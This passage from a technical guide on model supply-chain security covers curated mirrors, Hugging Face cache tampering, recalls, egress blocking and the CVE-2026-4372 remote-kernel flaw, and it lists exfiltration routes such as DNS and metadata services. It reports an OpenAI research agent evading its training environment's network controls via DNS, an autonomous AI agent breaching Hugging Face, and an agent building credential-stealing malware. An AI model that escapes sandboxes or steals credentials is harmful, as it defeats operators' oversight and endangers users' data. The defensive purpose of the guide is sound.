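6. **Storage.** A publishing program checks both signatures, copies the files from quarantine, hashes them again and stores each file under its hash. No other account can write to the mirror.
7. **Service.** A web server delivers the files to internal machines. Neither the server nor its clients can write to the storage.
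8. **Logging.** The server records which machine fetched which version and when. It can add entries to the log but can't change or delete old ones.

The inspectors' copy should never go into the mirror. Running a model that contains hostile code may change the files on the test machine, so the publishing program has to use the untouched copy in quarantine. The team should also wipe the test machine after each model.

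Storing files by hash prevents an unnoticed replacement if the software that reads a file recomputes its hash. It also saves space, because two versions with the same weights need only one copy. The manifest has its own hash, which identifies the whole version. People want to request models by name, so the mirror needs a catalogue that links each name to a manifest. An attacker who could edit the catalogue could point a name at an older approved version, so the team should sign the catalogue too.

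General-purpose storage products may need stricter settings when used as internal mirrors. In Artifactory's older repository layout, uploading a model again under the same version number overwrites the earlier upload if the account has the "Delete/Overwrite" permission. JFrog says that Artifactory returns an error if the account lacks that permission. The uploader also types in the revision, which may look like a Git commit identifier. Unless the server recalculates it from the files, a familiar identifier in a private repository doesn't prove that the files match that commit.

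Hashing a 140-gigabyte model three times, for verification, publication and loading, takes only about ten minutes at 0.7 gigabytes a second, but reading the code and testing the model can take days. Engineers who have to wait may try to bypass the mirror. One solution is to let them try unapproved models on isolated machines without company data.

### What government guidance covers

Australia's cyber security agency published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025 and expanded it in March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined the new edition. A summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new sections on supply chain integrity assessments, revising risk management, quarantining and testing data, and testing model performance.

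The agencies put quarantine under data, not models. They recommend keeping outside datasets on isolated systems and moving them to internal storage only after automated tests. For models, they recommend a registry of specific versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved, which is close to a curated mirror. Compared with the admission procedure above, the guidance covers some parts better than others:

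| Part of the procedure | Recommendation in the March 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Exact versions | A registry of specific approved versions |
| Quarantine | Described for data only |
| Verification | Checksums, hashes and digital signatures |
| Inspection | Safe file formats, model scanners and performance tests |
| Write access to stored models | Only general advice on minimum permissions |
| Fallback to a public hub | None |
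| Recall of a bad model | An incident response plan and a list of components, but no procedure |

The agencies also note that a hash can't reveal changes made before publication. For poisoned models, they mainly recommend testing before use and at intervals afterwards. They add that the reference data for these tests needs protection too, because comparing against corrupted data is worthless.

This advice is general, and each organisation decides which measures to adopt first. An organisation could follow every recommendation on models and still have programs that bypass its mirror whenever a file is missing from it.

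### Inside the Hugging Face cache

Most programs that load models from Hugging Face share one cache layout. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* lists Transformers, Diffusers, vLLM and llama.cpp among them, so a single altered file can reach several programs on the same machine. By default the cache is in `~/.cache/huggingface/hub`, with one folder for each repository:

```
models--producer--model/
├── refs/
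│   └── main                  contains the commit "aaaaaa..."
├── snapshots/
│   └── aaaaaa.../
│       ├── config.json       -> ../../blobs/7cb18d...
│       └── model.safetensors -> ../../blobs/403450...
└── blobs/
    ├── 7cb18d...
    └── 403450...
```

The `blobs` folder stores each file's contents under its hash, which is SHA-256 for large files and Git's SHA-1 for small ones. Each folder in `snapshots` represents one commit and contains links to the blobs. Each file in `refs` records which commit a branch or tag last pointed to.

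To find a file, a program first needs a full commit identifier. If the revision it was given isn't one, the program looks it up in `refs`. Then it opens the file in the matching snapshot folder. If the file isn't there, the program checks a fourth folder, `.no_exist`, where empty marker files record which optional files the repository lacks.

None of these steps recomputes a hash. The name of a blob was correct when the library saved it, but it stays the same if somebody later changes the contents. A commit identifier likewise becomes just the name of a folder. Pinning therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can write to the cache:

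| What the attacker changes | Effect | Does pinning help? |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of a blob | Every cached version that shares the file changes | No |
| A link in a snapshot folder | That version loads a different file | No |
| The commit in `refs/main` | A program that reads "main" from the cache gets another cached version | Yes |
| The link to the safetensors file, replaced by a marker in `.no_exist` | The library may conclude that the file never existed and load a pickle file instead | No |

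An organisation can catch all of these changes by comparing the snapshot folder with its own manifest before each load.

People can also damage the cache by accident. When a program downloads a file, the library returns a path into the cache, and Hugging Face warns users not to modify the file there. If a developer edits `config.json` through that path to try out a setting, the change affects every program that uses that cache.

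### Directing programs to the mirror

Hugging Face's Python library contacts huggingface.co unless the environment variable `HF_ENDPOINT` contains another address, according to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*. An administrator can redirect it like this:

```
export HF_ENDPOINT=https://models.company.example/huggingface
```

JFrog uses this setting for Artifactory and also raises two time limits to 86,400 seconds (one day), because a proxy may need a long time to fetch a large model. Pulp, an open-source program for storing packages, uses the same variable. The example address in Pulp's *Using with Hugging Face CLI* begins with `http://`, so the connection is not encrypted. On a real network, anyone between the client and the server could replace files, so the address should begin with `https://`.

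An environment variable applies only to processes that receive it. Pulp's guide suggests setting it in the user's shell profile, but a background service or a container normally doesn't read that file, so it would go to the public hub without any error. A program, or any custom code it runs, can also change the variable. The setting is therefore only a convenience, and the organisation has to enforce the rule by blocking network access to the hub.

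### What happens when a file is missing

If a file is missing from the mirror and the program downloads it from the public hub instead, the mirror has failed. Because the program still works, nobody has a reason to investigate.

Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for serving language models, shows how this can happen. The source code of a development version, NVIDIA's *Dynamo LLM Library*, contains a function called `from_hf`, which obtains a model as follows:

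1. It looks in the cache for a configuration file, a tokenizer file and weights. If the weights are in shards, it checks that every shard in the index exists.
2. If it finds everything, it uses the cached model and contacts no server.
3. Otherwise, it requests the model from a ModelExpress server, a central service that downloads models for many machines.
4. If it can't reach that server, or if the server fails, it downloads the model directly.

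The cache check confirms only that the files exist. In one of NVIDIA's tests, every cached file, including `model.safetensors`, contains only `{}`, and the function accepts the model. The function also has no setting for a commit, so a caller can't request a pinned version through it.

The direct download makes Dynamo more reliable, but an organisation that used the ModelExpress server as its mirror would lose the mirror's protection during every outage. If 40 machines restarted while the server was down, all of them would try to get the model from somewhere else. An attacker who could overload the server could cause this.

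Turning on offline mode may not prevent downloads. If the model isn't in the cache, `from_hf` logs a warning that it is "attempting download anyway" and continues. The download code is in a separate package and may still block the download, but operators should test this before relying on offline mode.

An internal server can also fall back to a public source without the client knowing. Artifactory's *virtual repositories* combine several repositories under one address. If one of them combines the approved models with a proxy for Hugging Face, a client can download an unapproved model through the proxy while seeing only the company's own server. The address that production machines use should therefore give access only to approved models.

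Two requests test whether a mirror is the only source of models, and both should fail. The first is for a small model that exists on the public hub but not in the mirror. The second is for an approved model, made from a machine with an empty cache while the mirror is stopped.

### Caches that several people can write to

Teams often put the cache on a shared disk so that each machine doesn't need its own copy of a large model. If every user can write to the cache, one careless user can put everyone who loads models from it at risk.

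An attack on ordinary software shows how serious cache tampering can be. GitHub Actions, a service that runs build and test jobs, lets jobs reuse each other's cached files. A job without important permissions can plant a file in the cache that a job holding deployment keys later uses. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (2024) demonstrates an attack on the cache of Angular, a widely used web framework, that gave access to the deployment keys for angular.dev. A compromised package can also plant files by stealing the cache's credentials from an otherwise well-protected job.

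If a nightly job that tries out new models shares a cache with production, hostile code in one of those models can replace the files of an approved model, and the production server will load the replacement files the next morning. Separate caches prevent this. Production machines should read from storage that only the publishing program can write to.

The variable `HF_HOME` sets the location of a folder that contains both the cache and the user's Hugging Face access token, so a team that points everyone's `HF_HOME` to one shared folder also shares the token. Setting `HF_HUB_CACHE` instead moves only the cache.

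### When the mirror itself is compromised

An attacker who compromises a mirror can reach every machine that downloads from it. In August 2024, JFrog fixed a flaw in Artifactory, CVE-2024-6915, that let attackers poison stored files. GitHub Security Lab (2024), whose researcher Michael Stepankin found the flaw, reported that it affected only installations with at least one proxy repository.

BeyondMachines' *JFrog Artifactory repository manager vulnerability allows cache poisoning attack* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. It advises anyone running Artifactory on their own servers to disable anonymous access, or to remove the anonymous account's "Deploy/Cache" permission for proxy repositories, and then to install the update. The permission matters because a request to a proxy can make it store a new file, so someone who seems only to be reading can affect what others receive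 later. A curated mirror avoids this because requests never add anything to it.

GitHub's *Attacks on Maven proxy repositories* describes related attacks on Artifactory and a competing product, Sonatype Nexus. Specially made Java packages could poison the stored files or run code on the server without a login. A model repository might not work the same way, but one Artifactory server can hold both Java packages and models.

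Machines that load models should check the signed manifest themselves instead of trusting the mirror. If the signing keys are kept off the mirror, an intruder there can delete models or offer older approved versions but can't get an altered one accepted. A deployment policy that names the exact commit also rules out the older versions.

### Stale copies and withdrawn models

Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that when a program asks for the latest version of a file that has changed, the library downloads the new file and keeps the old one in the cache. This makes it easy to go back to an earlier version, but a dangerous pickle file also stays on the disk after its producer has replaced it.

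A model may also disappear from the hub while the mirror continues to serve it. Often that is exactly why an organisation has a mirror, since producers delete harmless models too. But the producer may have withdrawn the model because it contained malware or because of a legal problem with its training data. A daily program can look up every mirrored model on the hub and report changes for somebody to assess:

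- **The repository is gone.** Pause new deployments and find out why the producer or the hub removed it.
- **The old name redirects to a new one.** Confirm the new owner and update the record, because an attacker may be able to register the old name.
- **The producer has added a commit.** Read the description and the changes, then decide whether to review the new version.
- **A scanner or the producer has reported a danger.** Block the model and start a recall.

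The program shouldn't delete anything automatically. If it did, a producer who closed an account, or an intruder who deleted a repository, could shut down services inside the organisation.

### How flagged models spread

A warning on a model's hub page may never reach the people who use the model. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) measured how far 16,977 flagged Hugging Face models had spread. The security company Protect AI had flagged these models by January 2026 for dangerous files, hidden backdoors in the model's structure or unsafe operations. The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the exact model names and used Hugging Face's records to find fine-tuned versions and *Spaces* (web applications that run on the hub).

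| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Projects that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Base models for fine-tuning | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The most referenced model, which Hugging Face uses for automatic testing, accounted for about 5% of all references. The most referenced model for actual use was lxyuan/distilbert-student, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. Protect AI had flagged its pickle file for possible code execution. The model had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces. Five of the repositories published container images that included it. People had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had switched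 to safetensors.

Nguyen and colleagues also traced how 1,156 Python files from 817 projects passed a flagged name to a loading function. They found no hash or provenance check in the recurring patterns. When the code checked a condition before loading, it was a practical one, such as whether a cached copy already existed. Their method picks out the most frequent patterns for each library, so it could miss a check that only a few projects make. It would also miss checks made outside the code, such as in a mirror.

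The researchers examined 554 places where code loaded a flagged model and judged 553 to be vulnerable. This probably overstates the danger on up-to-date machines, because the count includes calls to PyTorch's loading function that omit the `weights_only` setting, and since version 2.6 PyTorch uses its restricted reader for those calls. The search results also show only that a name appears in code, not that anyone runs the code. However, the search may have missed some uses, because it couldn't find private code or names that a program builds while it runs.

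The scanner's labels may also be wrong, so the study is a better measure of how models spread than of how many systems are in danger. For an organisation with a bad model, the important finding is that one model can be in source code, container images, derived models and running applications at once, so searching only one of these places can miss the other copies.

### Recalling a model from one bad hash

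Suppose that a producer announces that a file called `pytorch_model.bin` contains code that steals passwords, and publishes its SHA-256 hash, which begins with `9f3c21aa`. An organisation with a curated mirror could proceed as follows, with invented numbers:

1. **Block the hash.** The mirror stops serving the file, and the publishing program refuses to accept it again. The team keeps one copy in quarantine as evidence. If the organisation also has a proxy, the team blocks the hash there too.
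2. **Find the affected versions.** A search of the manifests finds two, because the producer had changed only the model card between them.
3. **Find the machines.** According to the mirror's log, 14 machines fetched one of the two versions.
4. **Find the copies.** On machines with the Hugging Face cache, the blob's name is the hash, so a search for the file name is enough. Elsewhere, the team looks for files of exactly the right size and hashes only those. This finds three more copies, in a home folder, in a backup and on a Windows machine. The team also searches the stored container images and finds two with the file inside.
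5. **Find the derived models.** Training records show that colleagues made two fine-tuned models and one quantized model from the bad version.
6. **Find the running services.** Deployment records list six services that use the model or one derived from it. The team has to stop them, because deleting a file doesn't remove a model that is already in memory.
7. **Clean up and check.** The team wipes the machines that loaded the file, replaces every credential that was on them and repeats the searches.

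The Windows copy needs the slower search because some Windows machines don't allow links. Hugging Face explains that on those machines the library puts real copies in the `snapshots` folder and doesn't use `blobs`. Small files such as `config.json` also need extra care because their blobs are named with Git's SHA-1 hash. Git adds a short header to the content before hashing it, so an ordinary SHA-1 program gives a different result.

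Hashes can't identify the derived models because fine-tuning and quantization change the weight files. How dangerous these models are depends on what was wrong with the original. If its pickle file contained malicious instructions, saving the model again normally produces a new file without them. But the machine that did the fine-tuning ran the attacker's code when it loaded the original, so nobody should trust anything it produced afterwards. If the problem was in the weights, such as a trigger from poisoned training data, the derived models may have inherited it.

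The recall depends on records made months earlier. If the mirror keeps its log for only 30 days, the team can't use it to identify machines that downloaded the model before that. Training jobs need to record the manifest hash of their base model, and services need to report the hash of the model they load when they start. Some tools collect part of this information automatically. For example, JFrog's command-line program can record the checksums of downloaded models along with the software build that used them, which helps the team find container images made from a bad download.

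## Blocking network access while a model loads and runs

Hashes, signatures and mirrors control which files reach a machine, but some harmful files will get past them. Reviewers can miss a harmful line of code, and a producer can sign a poisoned model. Blocking egress, the traffic that leaves a machine or container, limits what hostile code can do once it runs. It works against both tampered and poisoned models because it doesn't depend on where the harmful content came from.

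### What an attack needs the network for

The attack through the fake OpenAI repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter relied on network connections at every stage. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the attackers used one domain to deliver the infostealer and another to collect the stolen data.

| Purpose of the connection | Example | If the connection fails |
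|---|---|---|
| Fetching further code | privacy-filter downloaded its infostealer in stages | Only code that is already on the machine can run |
| Receiving commands | The intruder at Hugging Face in July 2026 sent commands through public services | The code can only follow instructions written in advance |
| Sending data out | privacy-filter uploaded data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets | The data stays on the machine until somebody moves it |

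Attackers also need connections to other machines in the same organisation. The intruder at Hugging Face spread from one dataset-processing worker to several internal clusters in a weekend, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). Blocking only the public internet would still allow these connections, so the block has to cover internal addresses too.

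### CVE-2026-4372: one field that fetched code from a second repository

In February 2026 the security company Pluto Security reported a flaw in Transformers that let a model's configuration file bring in code from elsewhere. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* traces how it worked:

1. Transformers read `config.json` and copied nearly every field into its own settings, including private ones that only the library was supposed to set.
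2. One private setting, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code for attention, the calculation that relates each part of a text to the others. If its value looked like `owner/name`, Transformers treated it as a repository of *kernels*. These are small compiled programs that speed up calculations on graphics processors, and have nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.
3. Transformers downloaded that repository from the hub and imported it as a Python package, which ran its code.
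4. The model finished loading as usual, without a warning.

The attacker needed a free account, a repository with the hostile package and a plausible model whose configuration named that package. `trust_remote_code=False` made no difference because the kernel loader never checked it. The developers had protected the public version of the setting, `attn_implementation`, by replacing the file's value with the caller's choice, but had not done the same for the private version.

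Pluto Security's test package copied cloud credentials and an SSH key into a local file, then contacted an outside website to show that it could have sent them out. It also contained empty functions with the names Transformers expected, so that loading would not fail.

#### Who was exposed

The attack worked only if the user had also installed an optional package called `kernels`. Sources disagree about which versions of Transformers are affected. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail* and GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) list every version before 5.3.0, and neither mentions `kernels`. Pluto Security gives a narrower range, 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and identifies the change that introduced the flaw, so its range is probably correct. If it is, a scanner that follows the NVD or GitLab entry will flag versions before 4.56.0 unnecessarily.

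Version 4.56.0 came out on 29 August 2025, and the corrected version, 5.3.0, came out 187 days later, on 4 March 2026. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions in that period. The `kernels` package had about 1.7 million, or 0.7% as many. Neither figure is a count of machines, because automatic builds download the same package repeatedly, and a ready-made container image can include both packages without adding to either total. Still, the `kernels` condition ruled out most installations, so Pluto Security's claim that it concentrated the risk instead of reducing it is only partly convincing. The remaining installations were often on servers with graphics processors, though, which tend to hold valuable credentials.

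#### The fix

Since version 5.3.0, Transformers has ignored `_attn_implementation_internal` and one similar private field when it reads a configuration file. It also refuses kernels from outside Hugging Face's `kernels-community` organisation unless the caller sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The kernel check is the stronger protection because it would still apply if an attacker found another way to name a kernel. Pluto Security would prefer a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones protects only against the dangers its developers thought of.

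Hugging Face released the fix within ten days of the report, but users had little reason to update quickly. The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability only in one line about kernels, and the CVE entry did not appear until 24 May, 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. Anyone who may have loaded an untrusted model with a vulnerable version can search stored `config.json` files for the private field, which should not appear in a downloaded configuration.

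#### Why the hashes would have matched

If reviewers had approved Pluto Security's example model, they would have pinned its commit, listed its files and recorded a hash for each, including `config.json`. Every later check would have passed, because the model's own files never changed and the hostile code was in the kernel repository, which was not on the list.

Reviewers could have added the kernel repository to the manifest, but only if they had realised that an ordinary-looking performance setting pointed to it. Even then, the setting could name a repository without a version, so the attacker could publish a harmless kernel, wait for approval and replace it afterwards. Pinning the model would have fixed the kernel repository's name, but its contents could still have changed.

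Hashes would have helped only if an intruder had added the field to an honest producer's `config.json` after the review, because the file would then no longer have matched its hash.

A closed network would have stopped the attack in all of these cases, since Transformers could not have downloaded the package. This assumes that the network had no route to the hub and that the machine's cache was clean. A proxy that fetches anything on request would have delivered the hostile kernel, while a curated mirror would have blocked it. The kernel might also have been in the cache already if somebody had loaded the model on a connected machine that shared the cache.

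Other safety settings have failed in similar ways. Red Hat (2026) describes a flaw in Transformers 5.2.0 in which a repository's configuration data overrode `trust_remote_code` while the library loaded LightGlue, a model for matching points between images. GitLab lists it as CVE-2026-5241 and warns that remote code ran even for users who had explicitly turned it off. PyTorch versions before 2.6 had a flaw that let a model file run code despite the `weights_only` setting, and Diffusers had three flaws that bypassed `trust_remote_code`. It is therefore sensible to assume that any load may run hostile code. Pluto Security draws the same conclusion and recommends loading models in isolated containers without credentials, outgoing connections or unnecessary access to files.

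### Four layers of blocking

| Layer | What enforces it | What hostile code needs to get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Offline switch in a library | The library itself | Any other way of opening a connection |
| Container without a network interface | The host's operating system | An escape from the container, or a shared file or socket |
| Default-deny egress rules | The cluster's network software | An exception, or a gap in the rules |
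| Separate virtual machine without a network card | The hypervisor | An escape from the virtual machine, or a shared file |

#### Offline switches

Hugging Face's *Environment variables* documents the `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` switch. When it is on, the company's Python library makes no calls to the hub, reads only cached files and raises an error if a file is missing. According to an answer in the forum thread *Setting up vLLM in an airgapped environment*, vLLM can then serve a cached model under its usual hub name.

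The switch affects only programs that check it. Hostile Python code can open its own connection or start another program, as Pluto Security's test package did when it ran the download tool `curl`. The switch could still have prevented CVE-2026-4372, because legitimate software fetched the kernel before any hostile code was running. If that software downloaded through Hugging Face's library, offline mode should have blocked the download. An offline switch is worth setting to guard against unexpected downloads, but it does not protect against hostile code already on the machine.

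#### Containers without a network

Docker, a widely used program for running containers, lets them make outgoing connections by default, according to its *Networking overview*. The option `--network none` blocks these connections. Docker's *None network driver* shows that such a container has only a loopback device, which connects programs inside the container to each other. Hostile code can't turn the network back on by changing a variable, because the container has no device that connects to anything outside it.

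The container still shares the host's operating system kernel. A flaw in that kernel, or a careless setting, can let code escape to the host and use its network connections. One version of the malware in the fake Qwen2 models could break out of a container. Administrators should also avoid giving the container access to Docker's control socket, because code inside the container could use it to start a new container with network access.

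#### Default-deny egress rules

A model server needs a network, so `--network none` is usually too strict for it. Kubernetes can instead forbid all outgoing connections except those on a list. Its rules apply to *pods*, groups of one or more containers that share a network address. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* sets out several conditions that are easy to miss:

- A policy has no effect unless the cluster uses a network plugin that enforces it. Kubernetes accepts the policy either way, so an administrator may see it listed and assume that it works.
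- Policies only ever add permissions. If one policy allows nothing and another allows connections to a database, the pod can reach the database.
- A pod can always exchange traffic with the server it runs on.
- Most plugins ignore the policy for a pod that uses its server's network directly, through a setting called `hostNetwork`.
- A pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may run without protection for a while.
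- The rules cover the common protocols TCP, UDP and SCTP. Plugins differ in how they treat others, such as the one behind the `ping` command.

#### Separate virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own operating system kernel, so hostile code that breaks out of a container inside it still has to get past the hypervisor. The administrator can leave out the network card or filter the virtual machine's traffic on the host. Filtering inside the virtual machine is weaker because code with administrator rights there could change the rules.

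The extra layer takes more work because someone has to assign graphics processors to the virtual machine and keep a second operating system up to date. It makes most sense for models that nobody has reviewed or that come from producers the organisation doesn't know. For an approved model on a server without valuable credentials, a container with a closed network is usually a reasonable choice.

### A minimal setup for an offline batch job

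Suppose that a company wants to classify a folder of documents overnight. The job needs a model, the documents and a place for its results, and no connections at all. On a server with the approved model already on disk, this command is enough:

```
docker run --rm --network none --gpus all \
    -e HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 \
    -e HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1 \
    -v /srv/models/approved:/model:ro \
    -v /srv/jobs/42/input:/input:ro \
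    -v /srv/jobs/42/output:/output \
    model-runner:VERSION python classify.py
```

`--network none` blocks network access. The two variables only stop libraries that check them from attempting connections that would fail anyway. The `:ro` suffix makes a folder read-only, so hostile code can't alter the model or the documents. The only shared folder it can write to is `/output`. The program must load the model from `/model`, and the container image must already include every package it needs.

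Running `ip link show` in a container with the same network option should list a single device, `lo`.

### A minimal setup for a model server

A model server has to accept requests and answer them, but it doesn't need to start any connections. The distinction works because a firewall can tell which side opened a connection. This Kubernetes policy lets pods labelled `gateway` connect to the model server on port 8000:

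```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: model-server
  namespace: models
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: model-server
  policyTypes:
    - Ingress
    - Egress
  ingress:
    - from:
        - podSelector:
            matchLabels:
              app: gateway
      ports:
        - protocol: TCP
          port: 8000
```

The policy lists `Egress` as a type but contains no egress rules, so it permits no outgoing connections. Kubernetes automatically allows replies on a permitted incoming connection, so the model's answers still reach the client. Health checks from the server that hosts the pod also still work.

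The weights have to reach the pod through a read-only disk, because the server can't download them at startup. The pod should also set `automountServiceAccountToken: false`. Otherwise Kubernetes normally places a credential for its API inside the container, where hostile code can read it.

Docker can provide similar isolation on a single host. The administrator creates a network with the `--internal` option, attaches the model server to it, and attaches a front-end container to both that network and one with outside access. Users talk to the front end, which passes their requests to the model server. The front end must not act as a general proxy, or the model server could use it to reach the internet.

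A policy that looks right can still let traffic through, so somebody should test it from inside the running pod. Requests to an outside website, another internal service and the cloud metadata address should all fail, and so should a name lookup. A request from the gateway to the pod should succeed.

### Routes that often stay open

#### Name lookups

Programs use the domain name system (DNS) to turn a name such as huggingface.co into a network address. Administrators often leave DNS open on otherwise isolated machines because so much software relies on it. An egress guide from Red Hat recommends starting with a policy called `default-deny-all-egress`, but despite its name, the example policy permits connections to any address on port 53, the usual port for DNS lookups.

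*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) found that a downloaded model could leak secrets through name lookups from a container with no other outside access. The paper also mentions that an OpenAI research agent used name lookups to get past the network controls of its training environment.

The batch job and the model server above need no lookups, so they can run without DNS. A service that needs names should use an internal DNS server that resolves only approved ones. Haryati and Zychlinski recommend this and a log of all lookups, because a refused lookup then alerts the security team that something on the machine is trying to reach an outside server.

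A bug in isolation software can also leave network access open. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-29018* describes a flaw that could let Docker's internal networks pass DNS lookups to outside servers. Docker versions 23.0.11, 25.0.4 and 26.0.0 fixed it.

#### Cloud metadata services

A virtual machine in a public cloud can usually get information about itself from a special local address, which is 169.254.169.254 on Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking* explains that every instance can reach the service at this address by default, and that the service provides credentials for the instance's role. AWS advises blocking pods' access to it.

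The metadata service is dangerous because its credentials may give access to something that can carry data outside, such as a storage account that the firewall permits. The service doesn't carry data out itself.

Amazon offers a partial defence called the hop limit, which is the number of network steps a reply may travel. A container usually adds a step, so a limit of 1 should keep the reply from reaching it. AWS's *IMDSv2* gives a default of 2 for machines that start from the Amazon Linux 2023 image, so that containers can use the metadata service. Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) reports that when the security company tested Amazon's container service with a limit of 1, this did not block access in every networking mode.

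The surest remedy is to turn off the instance metadata service on machines that don't need it, as AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* describes. A firewall rule can block the service instead, but it needs to cover the service's IPv6 address as well as 169.254.169.254.

#### Shared storage

Code in a container without network access can still write to any attached disk that isn't read-only. If a connected machine reads the same disk, hostile code can leave data there for another program to send, or replace a file that the connected machine will run. The credential-stealing malware that JFrog found in November 2026 looked for shared model folders and the Hugging Face cache as well as database settings.

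Read-only folders for models and inputs remove most of this risk. Each job should have its own output folder, and the program that collects the results should accept only plain data, because a pickle file in the output folder could carry an attack from the isolated machine to a connected one.

#### The model's own output

A model server must be able to send replies, so egress rules can't stop hostile code on the server from adding passwords or other secrets to them. An attacker with an ordinary customer account could read those replies and send commands to the code inside requests. Limiting access to known users makes this harder, but the most useful precaution is to keep secrets off the machine.

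A user's browser can also provide a route around the network block. If a chat page automatically displays images linked in an answer, the browser contacts the image's server, even though the model server can't. The page should show such links as text until the user chooses to open them.

### Testing allowlists against JFrog's November 2026 case

Many organisations allow connections only to a list of trusted domains rather than blocking the network entirely. On machines that load models, that list often includes huggingface.co. In November 2026 JFrog described an attack that sent stolen data to that domain.

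ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which a new account published on 24 November with a credential stealer in place of weights. The stealer ran if the user allowed custom code, and the repository also held copies of it in two pickle files. The stealer collected environment variables and any Kubernetes credential it found, then uploaded them as a new file to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. The attacker had put an access token with write permission into the stealer, so the upload worked even if the victim had no Hugging Face account.

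JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account released a second model, which had no weights or pickle files and received no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. The case shows that the method works, but JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

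Different network rules would have had very different results:

| Rule for the machine that loads the model | Could the stolen data have left by this route? |
|---|---|
| No outgoing connections | No |
| Connections only to a curated mirror that accepts no uploads | No |
| Connections only to huggingface.co | Yes |
| Connections only to huggingface.co, and no Hugging Face token on the machine | Yes, because the program brought its own token |
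| Downloads from huggingface.co, but no uploads | No |

ThreatRoundup recommends the last of these rules and suggests that the organisation's proxy block commits to model repositories. That would have stopped this program, but the suggested address pattern covers only models. In April 2026 JFrog had already found a malicious JavaScript package whose operator stored stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets (Satou, 2026, *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*). It is safer to permit only the requests needed for downloading than to block one kind of upload.

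Either rule needs a proxy that can read encrypted traffic, because downloads and uploads use the same server address. Kubernetes network policies can't inspect encrypted connections. The proxy is itself a sensitive system, since whoever controls it can read and alter everything that passes through it.

If an allowlist includes even one site where strangers can store content, attackers can send stolen data there. They like such sites because organisations rarely block them. An organisation can avoid this problem when loading a model by downloading the files elsewhere and giving the loading machine no access to the hub.

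### What blocking does not prevent

Without network access, hostile code can still do local damage. It can delete or encrypt every file it can write to, fill the disk, or occupy the graphics processors. Read-only folders and limits on memory and disk space contain this harm better than a firewall does.

Even with network access blocked, the model can also give wrong answers. An image classifier trained to misread marked stop signs will still misread them, and a language model with a hidden bias will still write biased summaries. Hostile code could also change a sound model's results before the job saves them.

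Some harm comes later, when somebody moves data out of the closed environment or restores its network access. A developer might copy a log file containing stolen passwords to a shared folder, or open an infected output file on a laptop. A team might save the container after the job and restart it with network access. Pluto Security says an attacker could change a user's startup files after the first load. Such a change would take effect the next time the user opened a terminal.

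The network block has to last as long as the process does, because code that starts while the model loads can keep running and use the connection when it returns. Afterwards, the organisation should delete the container and keep only the results it has checked.

### What a closed network costs

Blocking network access adds little work to a batch job. The organisation has to install the model and all packages beforehand, but a careful one does this anyway. A few common behaviours of ordinary software cause problems, though.

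Hugging Face's libraries collect some usage data (telemetry) by default. Blocking it doesn't affect the model, but the failed connection attempts can clutter the firewall's log and hide a suspicious one. Setting `HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` turns off telemetry in all Hugging Face Python libraries.

Even when a file is cached, the Hugging Face library normally checks the hub for a newer version and waits up to 10 seconds for a response. If a firewall silently discards the requests and the library checks 12 files one after another, the model may take two extra minutes to start. Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` skips the check.

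Some commercial software contacts its vendor's server to check its licence when it starts. Many vendors offer an offline licence or a licence server that runs inside the customer's network. If neither is available, the administrator can allow connections to the vendor's address only and keep that software away from untrusted models. Models that require users to accept terms on the hub are less of a problem, because users accept them before downloading.

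A closed machine can't fetch its own security fixes. The usual solution is to build a new container image on a connected machine, test it and replace the old one. This takes discipline, since the closed machine won't show a warning when it is out of date. But network isolation also makes a late update less dangerous. The fix for CVE-2026-4372 came out 81 days before the vulnerability's public entry. During that time, most users had no good reason to upgrade in a hurry, but those who loaded models without network access had protection even if they didn't know about the vulnerability.

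**Monitoring.** A server that can't start connections can't send out its logs. A monitoring program can instead connect to the server and collect the logs if an extra ingress rule allows it. Kubernetes network policies don't record blocked connections, so an organisation that wants alerts about them needs a plugin or another tool that records them.

Blocking network access causes many more problems for *agents*, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Haryati and Zychlinski note that an agent with no network access is nearly useless, because it can't install packages or read documentation. An organisation can run the model on a closed server and the tools in a separate container, which has its own short list of permitted destinations and only the credentials the task requires. This keeps hostile loading code away from the internet. It doesn't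 prevent a model with harmful weights from generating harmful tool calls, which the tools will execute unless another control blocks them.

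## Harmful models that pass every integrity check

Hashes and signatures can't reveal that a model was already harmful when its producer released it. Finding such a model requires other methods, such as searching the files for suspicious content, watching the model run or testing its answers.

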